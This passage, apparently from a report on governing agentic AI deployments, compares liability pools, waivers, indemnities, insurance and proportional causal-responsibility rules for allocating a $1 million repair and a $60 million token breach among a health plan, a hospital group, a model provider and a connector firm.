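*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a result from the economics of accidents. When several parties can each reduce a risk, a rule that leaves one with nothing to lose encourages it to spend too little on prevention. The connector firm has something to lose in the pool, but very little compared with the harm it can cause.

Suppose that $500,000 of security work would cut the yearly chance of the $60 million breach from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. This would save the signatories $1.8 million a year on average, but the connector firm would save only 3 per cent of its $400,000 stake, or $12,000. Sharing the cost of the work, as an alliance would, is not enough here because the breach is so much larger than the pool. If it bore a tenth of the cost, the connector firm would still pay $50,000 to save $12,000.

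The health plan, by contrast, would pay $250,000 and save 3 per cent of $44 million, or $1.32 million. The contract should therefore let the health plan order security work even if the connector firm votes against it.

A stronger remedy is to limit the waiver to losses the pool can cover. If the connector firm broke an agreed security rule, it would owe up to $10 million on top of its stake, and it would have to carry insurance for that liability. It would then save up to $312,000 a year by supporting the work. But an engineer who found badly stored tokens would again have a reason to say nothing. To avoid this, the contract could excuse a firm that reported the weakness before anyone exploited it and then fixed it promptly.

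### The alternatives on the same two losses

The next table compares the pool with other ways to allocate the losses. It assumes that the connector firm was at fault both times and can pay what it owes, and that the insurance policies pay out. "Pool alone" includes the full waiver.

| Arrangement | Who bears the $1m repair | Who bears the $60m breach |
|---|---|---|
| Pool alone | All four signatories; health plan $0.5m | Health plan $44m, hospital group $14.6m, model provider $1m, connector firm $0.4m |
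| Pool with a joint $50m policy above it | As above | Insurers $50m, health plan $6.5m, hospital group $2.1m, model provider $1m, connector firm $0.4m |
| Health plan accountable for everything | Health plan $1m | Health plan $60m |
| Connector firm's indemnity to the health plan and hospital group, capped at $10m | Connector firm $1m | Health plan $37.5m, hospital group $12.5m, connector firm $10m |
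| $50m policy for the health plan only, with a $2m excess | Health plan $1m | Insurers $43m, hospital group $15m, health plan $2m |

Making one firm accountable is the simplest arrangement. Nobody has to trace the fault before the loss is paid for, and the health plan has good reason to choose its suppliers carefully. But the suppliers risk only their reputation and future business. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes making the model's developer the accountable firm, as the law does with nuclear plant operators, with strict but limited liability and mandatory insurance. The proposal is for catastrophes and near misses, so it would probably not apply to either of these losses.

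*Delegation Rights* (2026) would give responsibility to whichever party is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. For the stolen tokens, that party is the connector firm. A firm that earns $2 million a year from the contract couldn't pay $60 million, which is presumably why the paper suggests that high-risk providers might have to carry insurance or post a bond.

Indemnities give the connector firm the strongest reason to prevent a fault that others can trace to it. They are worse at encouraging the firm to report one, because admitting to the bad update could cost it $1 million instead of $100,000. They also depend on proving who was at fault, which may be harder in other cases than in this one.

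In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a more exact way to divide responsibility. They define a party's causal contribution as the difference between how likely the harm was as things happened and how likely it would have been if that party had decided differently. Responsibility is proportional to this contribution, except that a party bears none for harm it could not reasonably have foreseen.

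Suppose the duplicate payments were certain with the connector firm's update and impossible without it, and that a check by the health plan would have halved their probability. The connector firm's contribution is then 1 and the health plan's is 0.5. If both could have foreseen the problem and paid in proportion to their contributions, the connector firm would pay about $667,000 and the health plan $333,000. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that investigators can't observe these probabilities directly and would have to estimate them from logs and replays. The pool avoids disputes over those estimates, but under it the hospital group would pay $150,000 for a mistake it had no part in.

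Insurance is the only arrangement in the table that takes most of the cost of the breach off the four organisations, but it would not pay for the repair, which costs less than the excess. A joint policy would protect the hospital group too, but it may be hard to buy. The limits on specialised cover are set for one policyholder, and this policy would have to cover four, whoever was at fault. Insurers would also have to give up the right to recover their money from the connector firm, whose poor security caused the loss. They might agree only if their own assessor could inspect how the firm stores its tokens.
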